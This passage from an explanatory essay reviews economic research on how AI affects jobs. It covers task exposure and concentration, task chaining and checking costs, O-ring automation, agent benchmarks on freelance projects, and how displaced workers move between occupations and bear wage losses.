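Jobs can also still be at risk when exposure is concentrated. Improving four of a job's five tasks produces the same concentration as improving one, so concentration saves the same number of jobs in both cases, but mean exposure is four times as high when four tasks improve.

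Employment would fall further if people in the model were more willing to leave a job when its pay falls. A ζ of 0.42 means that a 10% pay cut reduces the number willing to do a job by only about 4%. In the last row, the main effect is on pay, which falls by about 35%. Like most basic task models, this one can't show how many bookkeepers would become unemployed.

A specialised tool can raise employment if it is good enough. When only one task improves, mean exposure grows in proportion to the improvement, but concentration grows with the square of the improvement. With the values above, the bookkeeper's employment starts to rise once the price of invoice-checking software has fallen by about 86%. But the equation is an approximation for small changes, so this threshold and the 16% in the last row are both imprecise.

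### AI in American firms from 2010 to 2023

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues identified the tasks each firm used AI for from the online CVs of the people who built the systems. Their data include about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from publicly traded companies. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from the descriptions of about 500,000 jobs. For example, one JPMorgan employee had worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in lending. They matched this to the credit analyst's task of reporting on how risky a loan would be.

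They compared every use of AI with about 20,000 tasks from O\*NET, and counted a task as exposed to a use if the two descriptions were among the most similar 5% of all pairs. They then calculated mean exposure and concentration for each occupation in each firm, giving more weight to firms with more uses of AI. Sales managers and telemarketers, for instance, had similar mean exposure to AI that automates dealings with customers. But sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller job losses for them.

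Similar wording doesn't show whether AI replaces people at a task or helps them with it, but job advertisements give some indication. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by about 2% over five years, relative to the skills for other tasks in the same job. The effect is small, but it points towards replacement.

A firm may automate a job because it can't find staff for it, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked for firms that found AI cheaper to adopt for reasons unrelated to their own plans. For example, State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial companies, but State Street has traditionally recruited from universities in New England and BNY Mellon from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later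 produces more AI specialists, the company that recruits there can hire them more easily. The researchers used hiring patterns from 2005 to 2009, before modern AI tools spread, to predict how much AI each firm would use. They used other firms' behavior to predict which tasks it would use AI for.

In the first version of their research, from February 2025, Hampole and colleagues used a different instrument, based on which other companies each firm usually recruited from. They found that one standard deviation more mean exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, while one standard deviation more concentration raised it by about 8%. The September 2025 revision, which used the university instrument, puts the effects at 14.5% and 7.5% over five years. The estimates barely moved when the instrument changed, which is reassuring. They also hold, though slightly weaker,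 when the researchers leave out high-tech industries, the 50 firms with the most AI workers and the 50 universities that produced the most of them.

The size of the concentration effect is less certain than its direction. When estimated without an instrument, the increase in employment from one standard deviation more concentration is only 1.3% to 1.9%. Hampole and colleagues attribute the gap between this and the estimate with an instrument to measurement error, since many firms have too few uses of AI for concentration to be measured well. That is plausible, but it means the offset could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

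The overall effect on employment was small. One standard deviation more AI use raised a firm's total employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. Highly paid occupations had the highest mean exposure, which by itself would have cut the share of employment in the best-paid jobs by about 7%. But their exposure was more concentrated, and they were more common in the firms that grew. With all three effects combined, the best-paid jobs gained about 3%, and the middle 60% of the pay distribution hardly changed.

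Some occupations still lost employment share. Business and financial jobs lost 2.2% of their share, mainly because AI could do many of their tasks. AI could do almost none of the work in food preparation and serving, but those jobs lost 4.6% because restaurants and similar employers rarely used AI and grew more slowly than firms that did. These are relative changes, so they don't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

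This research supports the model mainly for task-specific AI. The data end in 2023 and cover only AI that a firm's own staff developed or adapted, such as systems for forecasting sales or detecting fraud. A firm that buys all its employees access to a language model may not appear in them. Mean exposure and concentration also tended to rise together in this period (correlation 0.67), so when AI covered more of a job, it usually did so unevenly. If general-purpose models raise mean exposure without raising concentration, the offset that kept the overall effect small could be much weaker.

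### Patents and occupations since 1850

Schmidt and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of American firms, applied the model to a much longer period, comparing patents with census records of employment from 1850 to 2020. Since the first official dictionary of American occupations dates from 1939, they used a language model with web search to list the tasks of each occupation in each decade, about 14 per occupation. They counted an occupation as exposed to a decade's technology if its tasks resembled the text of new patents. For example, patents for automatic telephone exchanges matched the tasks of telephone operators, and patents for refrigerators matched those of ice dealers.

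Over ten years, occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less. Those whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated grew 6 to 7 points more. Both effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in how fast occupations grow, which has a standard deviation of about 75%.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of mean exposure than for the effect of concentration. When the researchers allow for how much manual and mental work each occupation involved at the start, the effect of mean exposure shrinks slightly but remains clear, while the effect of concentration falls sharply and becomes imprecise. The effect of concentration may therefore partly reflect the kind of work people in an occupation do, not only their ability to switch between tasks.

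The estimates are also weak for 1880 to 1920. Mass immigration and the spread of factories changed employment in those years, and the census categories were less consistent than later ones. In a published comment on Schmidt and colleagues' work, the economist William Kerr adds that a modern language model's descriptions of old occupations may reflect today's knowledge. The generated task lists resemble the official ones for 1940, 1980 and 2010, but nobody can make that comparison for the nineteenth century.

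Whether a technology replaced people depended on the kind of task. Exposure of manual tasks to new technology was associated with falling employment throughout the period after 1910. Exposure of mental tasks was associated with rising employment between 1910 and 1970, when a typical invention was a calculating machine that accountants could use. In the data for 1960 to 2020, which cover the spread of computers, exposure of mental tasks was associated with falling employment. In the model's terms, ν for mental work seems to have risen as machines became able to do more of it by themselves. A tool that helps with every mental task in a job can therefore raise employment at one stage of its development and lower it at a later one.

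Among people already working in an occupation, those aged 16 to 25 gained about twice as much from concentration over the next ten years as their older colleagues did. Switching to different tasks is probably easier for people who have not spent decades on the old ones. Over 20 years, high mean exposure reduced employment most among those who were 46 to 65 at the start.

### Scenarios for AI

Schmidt and colleagues also used the model to estimate how AI might shift employment between occupations over ten years. They assumed AI can do any mental task that takes less than a year to learn, and gave half weight to mental tasks that take one to five years. By this measure, about a third of all tasks are exposed. They also assumed the price of AI falls by about 14% a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015. In a second version, they used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which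 tasks language models can help with.

| Occupations compared | Change in relative demand per year, main scenario | With Eloundou and colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth with least educated fifth | −0.65% | −1.21% |
| Managers with production, transport and construction workers | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales and professional workers with the same group | −0.29% | −0.82% |
| Clerical and technical workers with the same group | −0.85% | −1.12% |
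| Fifth with the most women with the fifth with the fewest | −0.53% | −0.56% |

A change of 0.65% a year adds up to about 6% over ten years. The direction is more striking than the size because it reverses a long trend. The same researchers estimate that between 1910 and 2020, technology raised demand for the most educated occupations relative to the least educated by 1.1 percentage points a year. In these scenarios, AI favours lower-paid and less educated occupations, and clerical and technical workers do worst. Much clerical work consists of mental tasks that people can learn quickly, so AI covers it deeply and evenly.

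The assumptions largely determine this direction. If AI can do mental tasks but no physical ones, demand is bound to shift towards physical work. Kerr points out that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and if they succeed, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat. Giving half weight to mental tasks that take longer to learn also looks cautious now that models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. Counting these tasks in full would add exposure mainly in skilled office work.

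The scenarios also omit new tasks, which could help any of these groups. The main scenario does include new products, but they make little difference. Without them, the gap between the most and least educated occupations would widen by 0.71% a year instead of 0.65%.

The value of ν in the scenarios comes from the historical relationship between patents and employment. Using it for AI assumes that AI will replace labour about as readily as earlier technologies did. If AI replaces labour more readily, mean exposure will lead to more job losses than these figures suggest.

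### Expert and inexpert tasks

In Hampole and colleagues' model, an occupation's pay and employment rise and fall together, because more people want a job that pays better. Evidence on wages suggests the relationship is more complicated. In *Labor, Despite AI* (2026), Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues linked American tax records to a survey of firms to study those that had adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. After adoption, wages grew 2% to 3% faster for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for less exposed colleagues at the same firm, and the exposed workers were no more likely to be laid off.

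That is hard to reconcile with the finding that mean exposure reduces demand, even though Chequer and colleagues used the same method of matching AI to tasks. Averages may hide some workers' losses, which could explain part of the difference. At firms that cut staff, exposed workers' wages fell behind by roughly 6% to 7%. The survey may also have come too early to capture the effects of recent general-purpose models.

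Another possible explanation is that automation changes who is qualified for a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from the observation that everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all its remaining tasks. If software takes over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder on average and fewer people can do it, so pay rises while employment falls. If it takes over the tasks that required expertise, more people can do the job, so employment rises while pay falls.

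Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Those tasks were among the easier parts of an accounting clerk's job but among the harder parts of an inventory clerk's.

| | What remained for people | Employment, 1980 and 2018 | Typical hourly pay after inflation, 1980 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly solving problems and making decisions | 1.62 million, 1.11 million | $13.07, $18.17 |
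| Inventory clerks | Mostly counting, stocking and weighing goods | 0.54 million, 1.48 million | $14.30, $12.43 |

Taxi drivers are another case. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson says that knowing the local streets used to set good drivers apart, until satellite navigation automated that knowledge. This lowered pay but led to many more drivers.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify lost and new tasks, and used each task's vocabulary to judge how much expertise it required. Specialist words are rare in ordinary English and tend to appear in predictable contexts, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks generally had rising pay and falling employment relative to other occupations, while those that lost expert tasks showed the opposite pattern.

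Other explanations are possible for individual occupations. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each clerk could do more and the amount of accounting work was limited. The number of inventory clerks may have increased because online shops needed more warehouse workers. A task can also disappear from an official job description for reasons unrelated to automation. The pattern across hundreds of occupations is therefore better evidence than the two clerical jobs, which mainly show how the mechanism would work.

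The number of tasks in an occupation affects employment separately from their difficulty. Autor and Thompson found that occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, whatever level of expertise the tasks required. An occupation that loses a few expert tasks may grow because more people can enter it. If it keeps losing tasks, employers need less of its work, and it will shrink even though it is easier to enter.

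A general-purpose model could cause both kinds of change at once, because the same task can be expert in one occupation and inexpert in another. Drafting a contract may be the hardest thing a legal secretary does and one of the easiest things a senior lawyer does. If a language model takes over the drafting, secretarial work becomes open to more people, while the lawyer's remaining work becomes more specialised. Pay could then fall for secretaries and rise for lawyers.

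### Wide reach and deep coverage

An occupation's prospects depend on how much of its own work a technology can do, however many other occupations the technology also affects. The number of occupations affected does not appear in the first two terms of Hampole and colleagues' equation. A language model that only drafts emails might affect 500 occupations, but in most of them mean exposure would be low and concentrated in one task. Few of those occupations would lose many jobs, and some might grow. Telephone operators lost far more jobs to a technology that affected only them.

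Gemini usage suggests that general-purpose models still resembled specialised tools in most jobs in early 2026, so most workers probably had plenty of other tasks to do.

That could change without any increase in reach if models keep improving at most kinds of text work at once, as Mertens and colleagues found they have been. When a model gets better at every task in a job, mean exposure rises but concentration doesn't, which is the least favourable combination for employment.

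Firms that have automated most of the work also have a reason to automate the rest. Kerr describes a warehouse where machines do every task but one. As long as people do that task, the building and the placement of goods have to suit them. Automating it lets the firm choose a different layout or location, which can be worth far more than the wages saved. A job with one protected task out of five may therefore be less secure than its concentration suggests, unless software can't do that task.

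A technology tends to reduce demand for an occupation when its coverage of the occupation's tasks is high and even, but wide reach alone does not have this effect. Even with high and even coverage, demand does not fall if employers expand enough to make up for the loss, or if χ is larger than ν, so that cheaper work attracts more demand than software takes away.

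## Sequences of tasks, software tools and bottlenecks

Most tasks at work use the result of an earlier one, and someone has to pass that result along in a usable form. To chase an unpaid invoice, for example, a bookkeeper gathers the customer's records, works out how much is overdue and writes a letter. If the office has a specialised program for each task, the bookkeeper still has to export the results of one program, notice and correct a customer's outdated name, and enter the results in the next program. Engineers can connect the programs to pass data automatically, but each connection adds another fixed cost, and someone may have to rebuild it when either program changes.

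A general-purpose model that can use software tools can search the records, calculate the amount overdue from what it finds, and write the letter, all in one session. Even if it does none of these tasks better than the specialised programs, it removes the work of copying data between them. A better version of the model can also change what is worth automating at several points in a process at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, consider this an important difference between AI and other forms of automation.

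### How chains save checking time

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into an economic model of a firm whose work consists of steps in a fixed order. They use "step" for what most economists call a task, and "task" for whatever a person handles as one piece of work, which may contain several steps. A job is a run of adjacent tasks that one worker does.

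If AI does a step, a person spends v minutes per attempt giving instructions and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the person has the AI try again until it succeeds, so the expected time is v/q. If each attempt takes four minutes of the person's time and the success rate is 50%, the expected time is eight minutes. The firm compares this with the time a person would need to do the step by hand.

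The firm can also have AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain, and its expected time is

(checking time for the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Each additional step that AI does in a chain makes the whole chain less likely to succeed, but it doesn't add a check. If a person does a step in the middle instead, the chain is split in two, and someone has to check the AI's work on each part separately. It can therefore be cheaper to leave a step to AI even when a person is better at it.

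Here are some hypothetical figures for the unpaid invoice.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check AI once | AI's success rate | Expected minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering the records | 20 | 15 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Working out what is overdue | 6 | 5 | 60% | 8.3 |
| Writing the letter | 10 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The three steps take 36 minutes by hand. If the office decides on each step separately, AI gathers the records and writes the letter, the bookkeeper does the middle step, and the total is 26.2 minutes. If AI does all three and the bookkeeper checks only the letter, the total is 7.8 minutes. AI gets all three steps right in 51% of attempts, so the bookkeeper checks about two letters on average. The bookkeeper is better than AI at the middle step, but doing it by hand would mean checking the records first, which takes 15 minutes. In Demirer and colleagues' own example,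 AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time, and a chain still cuts the total from 35.4 units of time to 15.6.

The weakest assumption is that a quick look at the final result reveals any earlier mistake. A well-written letter can demand the wrong amount. If the bookkeeper had to spend 15 minutes checking each letter against the records, the chain would take 29 minutes, longer than handling the steps separately. Demirer and colleagues point out that their result still holds if checking time grows with the length of the chain, provided each added step needs less extra checking time than the step would take by itself. Chains should therefore become worthwhile soonest where errors show up in the final result, as when a program fails its tests.

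The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. But an AI that misreads an unusual contract will probably misread it again, in which case the bookkeeper may as well do the step by hand.

### Why the order of steps matters

The order of steps in a process can affect how much of the work is worth giving to AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well (8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, 70% success) and two that it does badly (6 minutes by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If the good and bad steps alternate, the fastest option is to use no AI, which takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, a single check covers both, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

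In the February version of their research, Demirer and colleagues note that a lecturer does the background reading and prepares slides and examples in one block, so AI could do these tasks as a chain. A tutor does similar tasks between questions to a student, so AI would have to keep stopping.

Steady progress in AI can also lead to sudden changes in how firms use it. In another of their examples, an easy step and a hard one take 14 minutes by hand. The firm doesn't use AI until it succeeds at the easy step half the time. As that success rate rises from 50% to about 92%, AI does only the easy step and the total time falls by less than 4 minutes. Beyond that point the firm chains both steps, and the last 8 percentage points of improvement save another 6 minutes. An employer who saw little benefit from several releases of a model could therefore reorganise the work after the next one, even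 if it improved no more than the earlier ones did.

### Signs of chaining in how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two sets of data. The first covers more than 850 O\*NET occupations. Conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude indicated which steps people already use AI for. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the steps, so the researchers had a language model suggest one. The second covers 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement and order management. Practitioners had listed these steps in the order they do them.

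In both the occupations and the business processes, the steps people used AI for were next to each other more often than chance would explain. But runs of these steps averaged only 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, so most "chains" were a single step.

The researchers also compared similar activities in different occupations. People were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for an activity if they used it for the step just before, and the increase was similar if they used it for the step just after. These estimates account for differences between groups of occupations or between kinds of activity. The effect is large given that people used AI for only 13% of all steps. Using AI two steps away made no clear difference.

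The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps exposed to AI, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer steps. Across occupations, the effect of scattering was close to zero, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The February version reported a substantial effect for occupations, but the revised version does not.

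Demirer and colleagues emphasise that these are correlations. The conversations show what people asked Claude to do, but not whether it passed its own results from one step to the next. Neighbouring steps may also resemble each other, so that a model good at one is also good at the other. Comparing similar activities reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

### Hand-offs and the boundaries of jobs

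Chains affect the number of jobs as well as the hours in each, because work also has to pass from person to person. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's hourly pay is proportional to the skill the whole job requires, so

cost of a job = skill required × (hours of work + hours spent handing it over).

If handing off work took no time or effort, firms would divide work as finely as possible to avoid paying experts for easy tasks. A university doesn't hire someone to wipe the board during a lecture, because finding and instructing that person would take longer than wiping it.

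In one of the February examples, the first step takes 4 hours at skill level 2, the second takes 2 hours at skill level 4, and the hand-off between them takes 5 hours. Two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, and one generalist costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36, so the firm employs specialists. If AI reduces each step to 2 hours at skill level 2, one generalist costs 16 and two specialists cost 18, so the firm merges the two jobs, although a person still works on both steps.

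AI can also make narrow jobs more attractive if it writes good summaries of unfinished work, because these make hand-offs easier. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, draws the related conclusion that AI can change how tasks are divided between jobs without automating any of them, by making it easier for one worker to pick up where another stopped.

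### When every task has to be done well

A worker can become more valuable when a machine takes over part of the job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from a theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad part can ruin the whole product, the value of the work is better described by multiplying the quality of the tasks than by adding it up:

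output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the mechanism step by step. A worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If a machine does k of the n tasks, output rises as long as

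(machine's quality) / (worker's original quality) > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

For one task out of five, the right-hand side is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A machine that does the task less than half as well as the worker could therefore raise output.

In the hypothetical example below, a bookkeeper spends 8 hours a week on each of five tasks, and AI does each task exactly as well as the bookkeeper did at first. Output starts at 1, and AI costs 1.6 per task in the same units.

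| Tasks AI does | Bookkeeper's hours on each remaining task | Output | Output minus cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 | −1.40 |
| 5 | – | 1.00 | −7.00 |

The office gains from automating two or three tasks, but not from automating only one. If AI cost more than about 1.8 per task, the office would automate nothing, and once the price fell below that, it would go straight to automating two. Adoption can come in jumps because each task multiplies the value of the others, so automating the second task is worth more than automating the first. The fourth isn't worth automating here because by then the bookkeeper has 20 hours for each remaining task and does it much better than the AI.

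Gans and Goldfarb conclude that average exposure overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another like this. Based on a simple exposure score, one would expect automating one of the five tasks to reduce the need for bookkeepers by a fifth, but in this example it makes each bookkeeper more than twice as productive.

Their conclusion depends on whether clients will pay for better work. If clients are happy with the original quality, the bookkeeper can spend 8 hours on each of the four remaining tasks and stop after 32 hours. The office then needs a fifth less labour, in line with the exposure score. Even if clients do value better work, the number of jobs depends on how much demand grows.

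### The last bottleneck

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers when this might be true. If lawyers no longer review routine documents, they could spend more time on strategy and attract more clients with a better and cheaper service, or there could be less work and fewer lawyers.

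In the extreme case of the bookkeeper example, AI does four of the five tasks, and the bookkeeper spends all 40 hours on the fifth, doing it five times as well as before. The bookkeeper's contribution is the difference between the office's output in this case and what it would be if AI did all five tasks.

| AI's quality (bookkeeper's original quality = 1) | Output with the bookkeeper | Output with AI alone | Bookkeeper's contribution |
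|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

At first, better AI makes the bookkeeper more valuable. The bookkeeper's contribution peaks when the AI's quality is 4, then falls quickly, and disappears once the AI can do the last task equally well. Rising pay would therefore be a poor sign that the job is safe. As a share of output, the bookkeeper's contribution falls throughout, from 60% to 40% to 20%. How much of that contribution the bookkeeper receives as pay is uncertain. Gans warns that wages become harder to predict as full automation becomes credible, because the employer has a better alternative to hiring a person.

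The example unrealistically assumes that spending five times as long on advice makes it five times better, and multiplying five qualities together exaggerates all the numbers. Under more realistic assumptions, the bookkeeper's contribution would disappear sooner. If 40 hours made the advice only twice as good as 8 hours did, it would disappear when the AI's quality reached 2.

Jobs with few tasks reach this stage first. Imas argues that firms also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one, because only then can they save the whole wage. Spending $10 million to automate a task is a much better investment if it is the worker's only remaining task than if 19 others remain. Imas therefore considers long-haul truck drivers at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants are much more exposed to AI. Driving software is task-specific AI, so a specialised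 system can threaten a narrow job more than a general-purpose model threatens a broad one.

### Whole sequences and the people who remain

Specialised systems leave people with the work between tasks, and a general-purpose model can take over that work too. Suppose the bookkeeping office sends 1,000 letters a week about unpaid invoices. This takes 15 people by hand, 11 if AI does the first and last steps and a person does the one in between, and about three if a general-purpose model does all the steps in a chain. AI is equally good at every step in the last two cases, so the difference of eight jobs comes entirely from checking and from the middle step.

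Whether the office keeps the other 12 people depends on what other work it has. If phoning customers recovers more money than letters do, and clients will pay for it, the office might keep everyone and do that part of the job better. The focus mechanism then applies to the work outside the chain. If the only human step left is checking the letter, extra time stops helping once the bookkeeper has found the mistakes, so the office has little reason to keep 15 people. Chaining and the focus mechanism are therefore compatible, and which one affects employment more depends on the human steps that remain.

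The workers who keep their jobs may not be the ones who did the automated steps. In Gans's model of job boundaries, protecting an expert's bundle of tasks can preserve the expert's job and still eliminate the less expert role whose task was automated. If AI writes a firm's letters and a senior bookkeeper checks them, the junior who used to write them would have no work left.

### Agents on complete paid projects

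Testing agents on whole projects shows how much they can do without anyone checking intermediate steps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, an average of about 25 hours each.

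When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed six projects (2.5%). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that eight months later Anthropic's Fable 5 completed about 39 (16.1%). Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, also ahead of every earlier system. Yanakiev (2026), in *Can AI agents replace freelancers?*, gives a top score of 15.8% on 7 September, so the best result did not improve over the summer. The projects lean towards design and media, so the index is a better guide to freelance work in those fields than to bookkeeping.

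Models succeed far more often on separate text tasks than on these projects, partly because errors compound across steps. If a project consisted of ten equally difficult steps and failures were independent, an agent would need a success rate of 69% per step to complete 2.5% of projects, 83% to complete 16%, 93% to complete half, and 99% to complete nine in ten. The arithmetic that protects the bookkeeper's last task also limits how many steps an agent can reliably complete in a row. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore multiply the number of finished projects, as may have happened between 2025 and 2026.

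Whether a 16% success rate is useful depends on why the other 84% of attempts fail. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 25 hours and a client can check the finished work in one. If failures were random, the client could have the agent try again until it succeeded, which would take about six hours of checking on average. But if the agent can do some projects and never the others, the client would check one attempt and then hire a freelancer for 84% of the projects. Checking and freelance work would then take an average of 22 hours per project, a saving of 12%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the projects require such different skills.

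A person who steps in partway can rescue some projects. Yanakiev reports that Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, found that pairing an AI agent with a human expert raised completion rates by up to 70%. Upwork has an interest in this result because it earns money when clients hire such experts, but a benefit is plausible, since an expert who corrects an early mistake can keep it from spoiling later steps.

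Even an agent that completed every project would not be ready to take over a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found that the work in them is well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelance project starts with a description of what the client wants and the files needed to make it, but much of an employee's work is finding out what is wanted and gathering what is needed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* explains that, besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, discuss it with others and sign the report. An agent could do some of these steps, but a hospital would have to give it access to the records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

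## Where displaced workers can find other work

How much people lose when AI takes their work depends partly on demand for the other jobs they could do. When telephone switching was automated, would-be operators could still become typists, but a general-purpose model might reduce demand for both jobs at once.

### Two similar jobs

Suppose a city has 1,000 bookkeepers and 1,000 payroll clerks, who all earn $30 an hour and could easily do each other's work. Software takes over some bookkeeping, so employers want only 800 bookkeepers at the old pay. Assume that pay falls until everyone has a job, and that employers' total spending on each occupation stays the same as pay falls, so they hire 25% more people if pay falls by 20%. How far pay falls depends on what happens to payroll work.

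| Payroll work | Bookkeepers and payroll clerks wanted at $30 | Bookkeepers who become payroll clerks | Hourly pay afterwards in both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands | 800 and 1,200 | 200 | $30 |
| Stays the same | 800 and 1,000 | 111 | $27 |
| Shrinks as much as bookkeeping | 800 and 800 | None | $24 |

In the last row, the bookkeepers can also do payroll work, but their pay still falls to $24, just as it would if bookkeeping were the only job they could do. If employers kept pay at $30 instead, 200 people in the middle row and 400 in the last row would be out of work.

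In the middle row, payroll clerks lose $3 an hour even though software does none of their work, because bookkeepers now compete for their jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that if an occupation has close links to highly affected ones, job mobility can raise its net exposure above a score based on its own tasks. A list of the occupations with the highest task-based scores can therefore miss some of the people who would lose out.

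### How far workers move

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimated how readily American workers move between 306 occupations. Fan measured how much each occupation relies on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, using about 200 O\*NET ratings. Fan then used ChatGPT to estimate whether generative AI could do each of about 19,200 tasks without human help, and whether earlier automation (robots, machines and software without AI) could. By these estimates, AI could do about a third of the tasks, and earlier automation could do a similar share.

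| Occupation | Cognitive skill | Manual skill | Interpersonal skill | Tasks AI could do | Tasks earlier automation could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 79% | 7% | 14% | 86% | 31% |
| Electrical engineers | 73% | 19% | 8% | 71% | 19% |
| Chief executives | 71% | 11% | 18% | 28% | 3% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 52% | 26% | 22% | 8% | 47% |
| Textile machine operators | 52% | 47% | 1% | 2% | 51% |

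An economist who retrained as an electrical engineer would still be in an occupation highly exposed to AI. Management is much less exposed and uses similar skills, but there are few jobs for chief executives.

Fan measured mobility by looking at how employment responded between 1980 and 2000 as automation changed the pay of different occupations. Average pay understates these changes because the people who stay in a declining occupation tend to be the best at it, so Fan followed the same people in the same jobs. By 2019, pay in an occupation that machines could do entirely had fallen by about 45% relative to pay in one they couldn't do at all. Without following individuals, the estimate would have been about 26%.

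If all moves were equally easy, a 1% rise in an occupation's relative pay would increase the number of people in it by about 3.1%. When Fan allows for differences in skill, the response is only about 1.1% between occupations that rely on different skills. Between occupations that rely on the same skill, it is 4.8% for cognitive work, 4.4% for interpersonal work and 2.1% for manual work. Moving from operating one kind of machine to operating another therefore seems harder than moving from data analysis to financial analysis.

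### How much of the loss falls on pay

When demand for an occupation falls, some people leave and the rest earn less than they otherwise would. Fan measures the share of the shock that passes into wages, which is the actual fall in relative pay divided by the fall that would occur if nobody could leave. In the city with two occupations, this share was about half when payroll work stayed the same and 100% when it shrank too. In Fan's model, it is

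share passed into wages = σ / (σ + λ).

Here σ measures how readily employers replace one occupation with another, and Fan takes its value, 1.34, from earlier research. λ measures how readily workers move in response to a particular pattern of pay changes, so it depends on which occupations the technology affects.

Fan illustrates this with two cognitive and two manual occupations. If demand shifts from one cognitive occupation to the other, λ is 4.8 by Fan's estimate, and 1.34/(1.34 + 4.8), or 22%, of the shock passes into wages. If demand shifts from both cognitive occupations to both manual ones, workers have to move between skills, λ is only 1.1, and 55% of the shock passes into wages. Each cognitive worker who stays then loses about two and a half times as much pay from a shock of the same size.

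Real occupations combine several skills, so the contrast is less extreme. Fan found that 20% to 50% of a shock from automation or AI passes into wages, depending on the occupation, compared with 30% for every occupation if workers could move equally easily between all of them. Factory and transport workers exposed to automation are near the top of the range, at 40% to 45%. If demand for their work falls by 30%, their relative pay falls by as much as 13.5%, compared with the 9% that a standard model would predict. The difference is smaller for the average worker, for whom 35% of a shock from automation and 37% of a shock from AI passes into wages.

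### Earlier machines also closed off alternatives

Exposure to a technology clusters when occupations that use similar skills are similarly exposed. To measure this, Fan split each technology's pattern of exposure into parts by how easily workers could move away from them. The part hardest to escape accounts for 44% of the variation in exposure to AI, compared with 23% for earlier automation. Population ageing and competition from Chinese imports were easier to escape because they affected a wider mix of occupations.

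These results weaken the argument that only a general-purpose model closes off displaced workers' other job options. Earlier automation consisted of many separate machines and programs, but it still affected related jobs together, because tasks that require similar skills often suit similar machines. An assembly worker who lost a job to a robot might have considered construction or transport work, but other machines were taking over tasks there too.

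Clustering does seem to be stronger for AI, but the most exposed workers still recover more of their lost pay by changing occupation than those exposed to earlier automation. When relative pay falls by about a third, moving makes up for roughly 27% of the loss from AI and 20% of the loss from earlier automation. Cognitive skills are easier to use in a different job, which more than offsets the stronger clustering. The largest shares passed into wages, 40% to 45%, are in occupations with little exposure to AI, where relative pay rises. Displaced office workers can't easily take those jobs, so the people already in them keep most of the gain.

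Fan observed how automation affected pay, but had to assume that the same level of exposure to AI would change pay by the same proportion. The AI results are therefore projections, based on ChatGPT's assessment of what AI can do. They also cover only relative pay. If AI makes the whole economy more productive, someone's pay can fall behind pay in other occupations and still be higher than before.

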